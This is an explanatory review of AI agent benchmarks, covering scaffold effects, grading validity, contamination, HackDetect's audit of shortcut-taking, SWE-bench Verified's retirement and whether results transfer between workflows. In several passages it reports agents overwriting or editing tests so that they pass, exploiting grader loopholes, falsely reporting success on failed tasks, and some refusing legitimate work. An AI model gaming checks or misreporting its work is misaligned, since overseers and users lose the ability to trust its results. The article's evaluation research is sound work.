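# What narrow benchmark results show about whether AI agents are ready for wider deployment

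## What do agent benchmarks measure, and what does readiness mean?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. For example, where a chatbot would answer a question about a customer's account, an agent might open the customer database, correct the record and email the sales team. Developers and outside testers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. The usual result is a success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists release, funding and deployment among the decisions that these scores influence.

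An agent benchmark tests a model together with its scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that turn the model into an agent. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in five scaffolds each on *OfficePrism*, a benchmark of 420 Chinese-language office tasks. When they changed only the scaffold, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 8.6 percentage points. For one model, Qwen3.6-plus, the gap was 15.4 points, from 53.6% to 69.0%. Chance explains little of this, since repeat runs changed the average scores of the four models they retested by less than three points. A success rate therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold, and a company that puts the same model into its own software should not expect the same figure.

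### One task, from instruction to grade

AutomationBench is a benchmark from Zapier, which sells software for automating office work. Each task simulates a small company with its own customer records, spreadsheets, calendars and mailboxes. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* includes one task in full.

The task begins with a single message that the company has just closed the Meridian Corp platform deal. The agent must mark the deal as won, send the win notice to the right team under the company's routing policy, confirm the customer's tier in a spreadsheet, convert the currency if necessary and look for open support cases. It has one tool for searching descriptions of what the office applications can do and another for sending requests to them. It can take at most 50 steps and cannot ask anyone a question.

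The simulated company's records contain several traps. The customer database holds three deals with nearly the same name. The currency sheet lists two exchange rates, and the agent must use the newer one, $1.30 to the euro, to convert €120,000 to the correct $156,000. An old row lists the customer's tier as "Mid-Market", while a newer row lists it as "Enterprise". The agent also has to find the email that contains the routing policy. Under that policy, notices about Enterprise customers go to the executive team, and also to the support-escalation team if the account has an open critical case. There is an open critical case, but it is recorded on the parent account.

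When the agent stops, a program runs six checks on the databases and mailboxes, ignoring the agent's closing message. The right deal must have the status "Closed Won". The executive team and the support-escalation team must each have an email with the correct details. Three other teams, which an agent would probably have emailed after a typical mistake, must have no win notice. All six checks must pass, so an agent that gets five right scores zero, the same as one that did nothing.

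Graders check the end state because steps that run without error don't reliably show whether the agent completed the task. In *EmailBench*, a Microsoft benchmark of email and calendar work (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), 99.7% of the best agent's tool calls ran without an observed failure, but the agent passed only 33.5% of the 206 scenarios. It could call a tool correctly and fetch the wrong message, or stop before finishing the task.

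In early December 2026, the best AutomationBench scores ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. Those figures depend on the strict scoring rule. *AutomationBench-AA*, an independent run of the benchmark by Artificial Analysis, scores agents on the share of a task's objectives they complete without violating a guardrail (a rule against certain actions). Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads with 79.3%. It completes 94% of objectives if violations are ignored.

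The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Shepard and Salimans (2026), who introduced *AutomationBench*, report that they made tasks harder whenever models solved them too easily. They also kept a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions to check that their test setup worked. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 97% on the simple set and 1.5% on the benchmark. Both scores are valid, but neither estimates how well Haiku would handle a typical day's work in a sales office, because neither set of tasks was drawn as a sample of that work.

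### From a score to a decision

Kirgis and colleagues distinguish three inferences between a score like 68% and a decision to deploy: from score to ability, from ability to usefulness in the world, and from ability to safe deployment. They call this a chain, but it is closer to a fork, because usefulness and safety both require that the ability is real, and neither follows from the other.

A benchmark has internal validity if its scores reflect the ability it was designed to measure. A coding agent may pass a test by copying the repair from the project's own version history, which makes its score too high. An error in the answer key can make a score too low. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026), a re-run of a 2024 office benchmark, found a task with an instruction to delay a meeting by two hours. The new time would have broken the task's own rule that no meeting ends after 6pm,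 but the old answer key marked an agent wrong for refusing.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for tasks, users and conditions outside the test. The simulated inbox in WorkBench holds 500 emails, while a real one has thousands, many of them spam. Styles and Miller therefore call their completion rates an optimistic estimate of reliability in deployment. Test conditions can also be harsher than real ones. The agent in the Meridian task is not allowed to ask which of three similar deals its colleague means, though in most offices the colleague would answer within seconds.

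Whether a benchmark's limitation affects internal or external validity depends on what its makers claim the score shows. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a cybersecurity test that cuts agents off after a fixed amount of text. If its makers present the score as a measure of general hacking ability, the cut-off damages internal validity, since a capable agent may reach the limit before it finishes. If they present it as the score of one model with one scaffold and one budget, the score is accurate, but it may not hold for anyone with a larger budget, which is a question of external validity.

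Whether an agent can do a task and whether it is safe to deploy are separate questions, because a pass or fail score doesn't show how the agent got its result. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error scores zero, and so does one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project. An agent can also do damage and still pass. One that closed the Meridian deal correctly but also sent the details to a rival firm would pass all six checks that Zapier lists, because none of them covers the rival's address.

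### Readiness, and the agent that is right 80% of the time

A claim that an agent is ready for deployment involves more than a success rate. It applies to a specific agent and workflow, meaning a recurring type of work with its own inputs, tools, rules and standard of success. It specifies the population of cases the agent will handle and an oversight policy, which is the rule for deciding which of the agent's actions or results a person checks. It also sets limits on error, harm and cost that the agent and the people checking it must meet together.

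*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the data company Scale AI, works through an example in which an agent audits past patient records. The agent might have to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A set of 750 cases represents the population. For each case, the agent gives a verdict and its confidence as a percentage. Under the oversight policy, verdicts above a confidence threshold stand, and a clinician reviews the rest. The limit on error is a minimum share of final verdicts that must be correct.

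They argue that 80% accuracy alone doesn't determine whether an agent is ready. Readiness also depends on whether the errors in the other 20% of cases can be found and how serious their consequences are.

Suppose an agent processes 1,000 expense claims and gets 200 wrong, and a clerk has time to check 300 and corrects every error in them. If the clerk checks the 300 claims the agent is least confident about, and these include 180 of the errors, 20 errors remain. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the same 300 checks catch about 60 and leave about 140, even though the agent's success rate is still 80%.

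The medical audits show a difference of this kind. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, with 72.8% and 72.5% of verdicts correct. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 70.9% correct alone, gave only five distinct confidence values, and no threshold worked except sending every case to a clinician. These review rates assume that reviewers get 90% of cases right, which Chatrath and colleagues did not measure. The 76% target is also modest, and to reach 85%, all 16 systems needed review of more than 90% of cases.

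Errors are hardest to find when the agent reports success. In April 2026, Shepard and Salimans found that agents did this in 72% of failed AutomationBench tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, 84% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked an agent to turn off an automatic email reply. The agent chose the right account and tool but sent the word "False" as text, where the system needed a true-or-false value. The system treated any non-empty text as true, so the reply stayed on. The agent told the user that the job was done and quoted the updated record as proof, so a reviewer who checks only the cases an agent flags as doubtful would miss the error.

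Styles and Miller also recorded how often agents did unintended harm, such as emailing the wrong person. GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Medium 3.5 completed almost the same share of tasks (61.3% and 61.4%), but GPT-4-turbo did harm in 22.3% of tasks and Mistral Medium 3.5 in 30.4%. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of the 690 tasks and did harm in 1.9%. Harm has become rare among the strongest agents because they rarely fail. Styles and Miller conclude that these agents now fail "almost entirely in harmless ways", but their own table contradicts this, since about 13 of Fable 5's roughly 16 failures were harmful.

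Whether a success rate is high enough depends on how much harm an error would do. An agent that is right 80% of the time may be ready to draft replies that a person reads anyway, since a bad draft wastes a minute, but an agent that is right 98% of the time may not be ready to send payments.

### Three ways to widen a deployment

A company might test an agent on billing questions from a few hundred customers, with a clerk reading every draft before it goes out. If the trial goes well, the company may then open the service to all customers, let the agent handle refunds too and move the clerk to other work. The good result bears very differently on each of these three changes, even if the company describes them as one decision to expand.

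Opening the service to all customers means more cases of the same workflow. If the trial cases were a fair sample, the success rate should hold, within sampling error, and only the number of failures grows. An agent that does harm in 1.9% of tasks causes about two harmful errors a week at 100 tasks a week and about 190 at 10,000. But the trial cases may not be a fair sample, because trials tend to start with easy ones. Within the same business functions, Liu and colleagues found a median pass rate of 83.8% on direct requests and 56.6% on requests that combined several conditions or steps. A company that starts with direct requests and later adds combined ones has changed the population of cases, even if it still treats them as the same workflow.

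An agent's score can drop sharply between similar jobs. The best agent that Singh and colleagues tested passed eight of nine tasks on mail folders but only two of twelve that involved changing a calendar, with the same mailbox and tools. The counts are small, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. The name of a department also doesn't help much in predicting which jobs will be hard. In OfficePrism, human resources was the easiest of seven business functions, with an average score of 80.7% against 51.6% for project work. In AutomationBench, human resources has the lowest top score of the six functions. The two benchmarks differ in language, models and tasks, and "HR work" covers jobs too varied to treat as a single ability.

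Moving the clerk changes the oversight policy, not the agent. The agent makes as many mistakes as before, and more of them reach customers. The trial's results can easily mislead here because they reflect the agent and the clerk working together. A benchmark such as AutomationBench, where the agent works alone, is closer to the new situation, but only for the tasks it contains.

The three changes also require different amounts of new testing. Chatrath and colleagues tie each finding of readiness to the exact agent, tools, population and scoring behind it, so evaluators need to run the agent again if the tools or the population of cases change. They may not need to if the review rule becomes lighter. If people check results only after the agent has finished, evaluators can replay the saved runs to see which errors the new rule would have missed, provided they confirm the rule on held-out cases,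 which played no part in choosing it. If people step in while the agent is working, saved runs are not enough, because each intervention changes what the agent does next.

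## Does a benchmark score measure the ability it names?

Deploying an agent more widely because of its benchmark score assumes that the score measures the ability the benchmark names. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, split that assumption into two conditions. An agent should complete a task if and only if it has the named ability, and the grader should pass a run if and only if the agent completed the task. They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

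One of the ten was τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the booking alone. The grader only checks that the booking is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. It scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%. Kirgis and colleagues found from the logs that other airline tasks contain errors that lower scores.

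Zhu and colleagues measured errors ranging from a few points in WebArena, a test of website use, to 100 points in SWE-Lancer, a test of programming. A flaw in seven of ten benchmarks therefore doesn't mean that all seven scores are badly wrong.

### How scores come out too high

A loophole in SWE-Lancer could inflate an agent's score by as much as 100 percentage points. The benchmark keeps its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent works. Without the password, an agent can't read the tests, but it can overwrite them with a test that always passes and score 100% without completing a single task. Published scores may not be inflated this way, but Kirgis and colleagues cite runs in which agents edited evaluation code so that it reported success.

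Weak tests inflate scores even without tampering. KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics chips. It runs the code on random numbers, always in arrays of the same shape and memory layout. Code that breaks on other shapes still passes, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised the share of programs counted as correct by 31 percentage points.

An agent can also exploit a regularity in how a test was built. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed a task in which an agent must infer from data which variables cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. Code that relied on this order scored 0.639 out of 1, while code that didn't scored 0.018.

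Agents with web access can look up the answers to many benchmarks, because those benchmarks are public. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six sets of medical questions and mainly an agent called Tongyi Deep Research. On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the agent came across the actual answer to nearly a quarter of the questions and got almost all of those right. But it already answered 72.5% of MedMCQA correctly without web search, so if the leaked questions were of typical difficulty, the leaks added at most about seven points to its total score.

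Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The estimate is rough because it compares questions where the search turned up benchmark material with different questions where it didn't, and assumes that both groups are equally hard. On MedMCQA they probably weren't, since the agent scored higher on the questions without such material (90.2%) than on those with it (86.1%).

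### How scores come out too low

Kirgis and colleagues also collected cases in which an agent scored lower for reasons that had little to do with its ability. Researchers at the AI lab Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by 10% by installing Python packages that the standard scaffold lacked. On HCAST, a set of software tasks, a scoring bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance look 16% lower than it was. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

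Some benchmarks also become less accurate over time. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer work, partly on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section had broken because the sites had changed since the benchmark's release and the grader checked for page elements that no longer existed. The broken tasks lowered the score of the best open-source agent on that section by 28 points.

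Refusals also count as failures. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that they had underestimated models' hacking ability because some models refused the task and others stopped partway through. Kirgis and colleagues did not quantify this effect. For a company choosing an agent, counting refusals as failures may be correct, since an agent that refuses legitimate work has failed to do it.

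Tight limits on how much text an agent can process probably affect more benchmarks than any of these faults. In one set of cybersecurity tests that Kirgis and colleagues cite, each tenfold increase in the limit raised scores by roughly the same number of points, up to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words).

Benchmark makers could catch several of these faults with little effort before release by checking that an agent that does nothing fails and that a scripted correct solution passes. Odd patterns in the results are also worth investigating. In CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one type of attack. The agents could reach the target server by a route that should have been closed, and closing it cut success rates by 10%. The grader also gave credit for another attack whenever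 the command SLEEP appeared in the database log, even if the database had never run it. This error inflated results by 32.5%.

### The audit of 15 benchmarks

Single cases don't show how common such faults are. In July 2026 Shao and colleagues published an audit of 2,385 traces, the records of individual agent runs, from 15 benchmarks. Their tool, HackDetect, uses a language model to read each trace after the run. It normally flags a score as misleading only if there is evidence that the test made a shortcut available, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the result. It therefore doesn't flag a score just because the agent opened a hidden answer file, if the agent then ignored it. It does flag a score when the grader gives full marks to invalid work, even if the agent attempted no trick.

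HackDetect was first checked against human labels. Reviewers read 53 traces from Frontier Science, a set of research problems, and judged that the agent had copied the solution from the source paper in 38, worked out the answer itself in 12, and answered from memory in three. HackDetect flagged 29 of the 38 copied solutions and two of the 12 that the agent had worked out. So it caught 76% of the copying, and 94% of its flags were right. It also matched all 21 human labels on traces from a second benchmark.

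This is decent evidence for one kind of shortcut on one benchmark. It is much weaker evidence about subtler shortcuts, such as exploiting the order of variables, which Shao and colleagues consider rarer and harder to spot. A benchmark's rate may be low partly because the tool missed some shortcuts.

HackDetect flagged 431 traces, and 355 of them came from two benchmarks, Frontier Science (331 of 494 traces) and AutoLab (24 of 36). The rate was below 22% in every other set and zero in five of them. Four of those five are internal test suites, whose answers are less likely to be online. The overall rate of 18% means little, because for five of the benchmarks the team audited only traces that already looked suspicious.

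The Frontier Science figure covers only runs that passed. Two models made 960 attempts and passed 494, of which 331 were flagged. If all the flagged passes would otherwise have been failures, the success rate would drop from 51% to 17%. Some of those agents might have solved the problem anyway, so the true success rate is probably between the two.

In five cases, Shao and colleagues could compare a score obtained through a shortcut with one obtained without it. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

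| Benchmark or test | What raised the score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The grader gave full credit to an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the grader | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback from the grader revealed the hidden target | 0.835 |
| Causal discovery probe | The data listed causes before effects | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Agents found the source paper | 0.447 |

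These are cases in which a shortcut worked and a comparison happened to exist. The team built one of them itself, and EdgeBench reports two others that were found while the benchmark was being built. They don't show how much a typical published score is inflated. That depends on how many tasks a shortcut affects as well as how much it adds to each. Wang and colleagues averaged over whole sets of questions, which is why they got a figure as low as 4%.

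### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Contaminated training data is harder to detect than a web search, because it leaves no trace in the run. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and became a standard measure of coding agents. In each task, the agent gets a real issue from an open-source Python project and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 were kept. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

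Bad tests were part of the problem. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the agent must make a diagram tool support Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests check features that the task description leaves out. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent without inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

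The other problem was that models already knew about some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter appeared around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's ID.

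OpenAI doesn't estimate how much this raised scores overall. If memory explains all 31 of GPT-5.2's unlikely successes, it added about six points to the model's score, plus any gain on sound tasks. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't state, an agent that solves the problem as described fails, while one that remembers the original solution passes. Near the top of the scale, higher scores increasingly indicated exposure to the benchmark.

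OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit of the replacement and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed them and judged 200 broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

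Most of the faults make scores too low, because the tests or the instructions penalise correct work. But some tests are too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review. If all the broken tasks were impossible, no agent could score much above 70%. An agent that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, through weak tests, good guesses or memory.

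Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, concludes that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, checks for leaks, the hidden requirements that tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would probably be the most useful to a buyer. For SWE-bench Pro, it would cover the roughly 500 tasks that OpenAI didn't find broken and would show whether the ranking of agents depends on the ones it did.

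### Has anyone checked the graders?

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) argues that the grading behind most agent benchmarks has never been properly validated. Caban divides an evaluation into three stages, which are the tasks, the simulated users that some benchmarks include, and the grading. Each stage has a validity between 0 and 1, and the overall validity is at most the product of the three. For example, if the stages have validities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, the overall validity is at most 0.42.

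For the grading stage, Caban needs a measure of how well the grader agrees with another rater. τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench have no such measure because they grade with fixed rules and have no second rater. A fixed rule gives the same answer the same grade every time, but that grade can be wrong every time. For example, a rule that checks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France will pass an answer stating that Paris is not the capital.

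Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 report no measure of agreement corrected for chance. The correction matters because two graders who each pass 90% of runs at random will agree 82% of the time. A broader claim, that about 80% of the papers use an unsuitable or incomplete measure or none at all, has much weaker support. Estimates of the share by Caban and three language models ranged from 61% to 84%, and the papers are not a random sample because Caban chose them to cover known types of failure. Caban acknowledges both limitations and bases the argument on the 26 papers.

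The formula, which Caban calls a heuristic, relies on flawed inputs. Caban gives τ-bench's retail section a task validity of 0.62, but that figure comes from the 38% of airline tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. Zhu and colleagues found that only 6% of retail tasks have this flaw, so the same rule would give 0.94. The formula also counts flaws as lost validity whether they lowered scores, as OSWorld's broken tasks did, or raised them, as τ-bench's impossible requests did.

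*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared official grading with expert judgement on WebArena, where a language model does part of the grading, and on four other web benchmarks. Caban's later claim that no such measurement exists for WebArena is therefore wrong. Experts reviewed 1,302 runs by agents built on four models. When the official grader passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the graders passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful.

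Together, those two percentages imply that the experts counted about one and a half times as many successes as the graders did. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports 79.0% and 53.8% for WebArena alone, which gives almost the same ratio. Graders vary a great deal, though. On WorkArena, a set of basic office-software tasks, the figures were 100% and 91.9%. The experts are an imperfect standard too, since on a subset of runs a second annotator agreed with the first 89.3% of the time.

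Zhu and colleagues had concluded that WebArena overstates performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. Both findings can be right, because Zhu and colleagues looked for ways to pass without doing the task, which wouldn't reveal successful runs that the grader failed.

A narrower version of Caban's argument is sound. Outsiders have checked several well-known graders, but usually long after companies began to cite the scores. The original papers on τ-bench, OSWorld, SWE-bench and WebArena didn't report how well their grading agreed with human judgement.

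### A benchmark tested on people

GAUGE, a finance benchmark from July 2026, is an example of a fuller check. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) give an agent three years of a company's accounts and ask for a spreadsheet that forecasts the business and estimates the value of a share. Earlier finance benchmarks typically graded such work against one expert's solution. To test that method, Lu and colleagues took pairs of professional analysts who had valued the same company and graded one against the other. The median score was 0.33 out of 1. The analysts agreed on the discount rate, which converts future income into today's value, in only 13% of comparisons. Graded this way, an agent as good as a typical professional would have looked incompetent.

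GAUGE therefore uses code to check whatever has a definite answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances. For some quantities on which professionals differ, it accepts a range of values drawn from 1,001 professional workbooks. A language model grades the quality of the reasoning against written criteria. Serious structural faults cap the total score. One workbook passed 96% of the checks but was capped at 40 out of 100 because its balance sheet didn't balance in any forecast year.

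Lu and colleagues then gave GAUGE tasks to 55 people, reasoning that a valid test should rank people by skill. Senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The lowest score among senior analysts, 83.8, was above the highest among junior analysts, 76.6.

Claude Opus 4.8, the language model that does part of the grading, matched the consensus of three experts in 86.7% of 460 cases, while the experts matched one another in 89.4%. It comes from the same company as the two top-scoring agents, so it could favor them. GPT-5.6-sol graded a sample of the same work about five points lower, but the difference was similar for every company's agents. The ranking changed little, and Claude Fable 5 stayed first.

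Fable 5 scored 53.4, between the students and the junior analysts. A workbook that met every requirement at a basic professional level would score 60, so the score is not a success rate.

The comparison between agents and people is less reliable than the ranking of people. Agents had 30 minutes per task, while people had no such limit and typically took three to five hours. Fable 5 finished all its tasks in about 20 minutes each, so the limit may not have hurt it much. Doubao 2.1-pro finished only a quarter of its tasks. It ranks eighth of the 24 agents when only finished tasks count and 22nd when unfinished tasks score zero.

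A score may also reflect a different skill in an agent than in a person. Lu and colleagues trained a model on 146 selected GAUGE runs. Its valuation score rose by 8.4 points, its score for assumptions fell by 4.9, and its overall score barely changed. They conclude that the model had learned the range in which professionals' figures usually fall, but not how to reach a sound figure for a particular company. Analysts normally learn both together, so a plausible discount rate is better evidence of judgement when it comes from an analyst than when it comes from an agent.

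## Do results on a few workflows carry over to other work?

Even a sound score covers only the tasks in the benchmark. Suppose a company has seen an agent handle invoices well and wants to give it supplier contracts next. The invoice results help only if the agent's skill with invoices carries over to contracts. Agents that are better at one kind of work tend to be better at others, but the same agent's success rate can vary greatly between kinds of work.

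### Which work the benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares agent benchmarks with the jobs people do in the United States. The researchers sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks. They used GPT-5 to match each sampled task to job families and work activities in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. Human annotators agreed with about 90% of GPT-5's matches.

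The benchmark tasks cluster in computer and mathematical work, mainly programming. That field accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for only 1.4% of the matches between tasks and fields of work, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and legal work for 0.3%. Yet these fields also have work that an agent could do on a computer. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. They suspect that benchmark makers favour work that is easy to describe and grade.

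Benchmarks also concentrate on two work activities, getting information and working with computers, which make up roughly 5% of US work when activities are weighted by their importance in each job. Very few benchmark tasks involve dealing with other people, although most jobs do.

These counts are rough because a short web search counts as much as a project that takes days, and because the sampling gave large benchmarks less than proportional weight. A benchmark can cover many job families with few tasks. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, covers 11 of O*NET's 23 job families with 220 tasks, while all 43 benchmarks together cover 13. But a family counts as covered if even one task matches it.

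The low share for legal work means that few benchmarks test it, not that agents are bad at it. How much this gap matters depends on how general agents' abilities are. If one ability determines performance on every task, a company can learn a lot about contract work from a coding test.

### Scores on different benchmarks rise together

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on pairs of benchmarks. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median across all pairs was 0.73. As a rule of thumb, a model that beats another on one benchmark will also beat it on a second about three times in four. Pairs from different categories, such as maths and coding, had a median of 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

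Factor analysis is a method for finding a few hidden variables that could account for the correlations among many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation.

*One Capability or Many?* (Louis Zhu, 2026) analyzed twelve benchmarks, including four that are closer to paid work: GDPval, the command-line test Terminal-Bench, and two successors to the customer-service test τ-bench. Among 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. The four work benchmarks didn't form a separate factor.

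Zhu then tried to predict models' scores on each of the four work benchmarks from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation between models, and a version with three factors accounted for 81%. The eleven always included the other three work benchmarks, which made the prediction easier. Zhu didn't test whether academic and technical benchmarks alone could predict all four.

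### What a general factor leaves unexplained

Part of the general factor reflects progress over time. Newer models beat older ones on almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the models span several years. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date cut the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate is so uncertain that the data are also compatible with no drop.

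This trend helps less when a buyer is choosing among models released within a few months of each other, as buyers usually are. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, split models by period and found that the main factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. If this fall is real, results probably carry over less dependably for current models. But the earlier period contains only eight models and the later one four, so this is weak evidence and mainly a reason to collect better data.

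Studies also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu cites earlier work that found three and eight. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changes in which models people test, and to sets of benchmarks that are too small and too similar. The second problem is serious here because factor analysis can only find abilities that the benchmarks test, and hardly any of them test negotiation or staff management.

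The largest unknown is what causes the correlation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to train each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

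The two worlds differ in how models perform on work that nobody has trained or tested them on. In the deep world, a model that gets better at coding should also get better at planning staff rosters, while in the contingent world it improves at rosters only if its developer worked on rosters or something close to them. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern in the scores. Models with this pattern did well on agent tasks and poorly on vision and advanced maths, and the five that showed it most strongly were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had focused on coding agents, and the benefit apparently didn't extend to everything else.

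Even if agents' scores on two workflows were perfectly correlated, a company couldn't tell from the correlation alone what success rate to expect. Every agent could score 50 points lower on contracts than on invoices, and the agents would still rank in the same order.

### How far a change of task can move a score

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) describes benchmark tasks as "a convenience sample, not a representative draw" from the relevant challenges. Benchmark makers who collect tasks that happen to be available and easy to grade, however many they collect, can't calculate how far their results are likely to be from performance on other work, the way a pollster can with a random sample of voters.

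A small change of subject can halve an agent's score. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) cites results from PHMForge, a benchmark in which agents diagnose industrial machinery and predict its failures. The pass rate was 84.1% on bearings and 42.7% on motors, although the tasks had the same format. The pass rate also fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were vague, as plant operators' requests often are. A company that had tested its agent only on clearly worded questions about bearings would have greatly overestimated how well it would handle motors or vague requests.

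Model rankings also shift, and seem to shift more as the tasks become less alike. *AgentVQA* (2026), which tests whether models can interpret images as an agent needs to, reports rank correlations of only 0.44 to 0.67 with three general tests of visual reasoning and science knowledge. Across 12 models, the correlation between its spatial-planning tasks and a separate interactive benchmark of physical tasks was 0.895. Correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 across six varied agent benchmarks that Patel and colleagues cite.

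### Rankings hold up better than scores

In March 2026, Ndzomga used results from eight agent benchmarks to test how well a subset of tasks could predict an agent's result on the full set. The data covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The hardest tests involved predicting results for agents added later or for scaffolds whose results had not been used to choose the tasks.

With the best task-selection method for each benchmark, the predicted rankings stayed close to the real ones in every test, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. The predicted scores were much less reliable, accounting for 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest test, 65% when the scaffold was new, and 54% when Ndzomga set aside a random fifth of the agents.

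A scaffold that raises every model's score by ten points would produce this pattern, because the models' ranking would stay the same but every predicted score would be ten points too low. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It found that, on coding benchmarks, adding a rating for the model to a rating for the scaffold predicted success almost as well as giving each combination its own rating.

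Ndzomga recommends running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts have passed, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. This is a sensible way to save money, but it is weak evidence that results carry over to other work. The chosen tasks are part of the full benchmark, so some of the agreement between the two rankings is automatic. The study doesn't test whether a ranking on coding tasks holds for customer service.

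*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) measures how agents' solutions perform on new cases of the same assignment. It has 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or making a database faster. The agent can try out its solution on some cases, but the final grade depends on hidden cases that an engineer should expect from the task description. Scores run from 0% for the starting solution to 100% for an estimate of the best attainable result.

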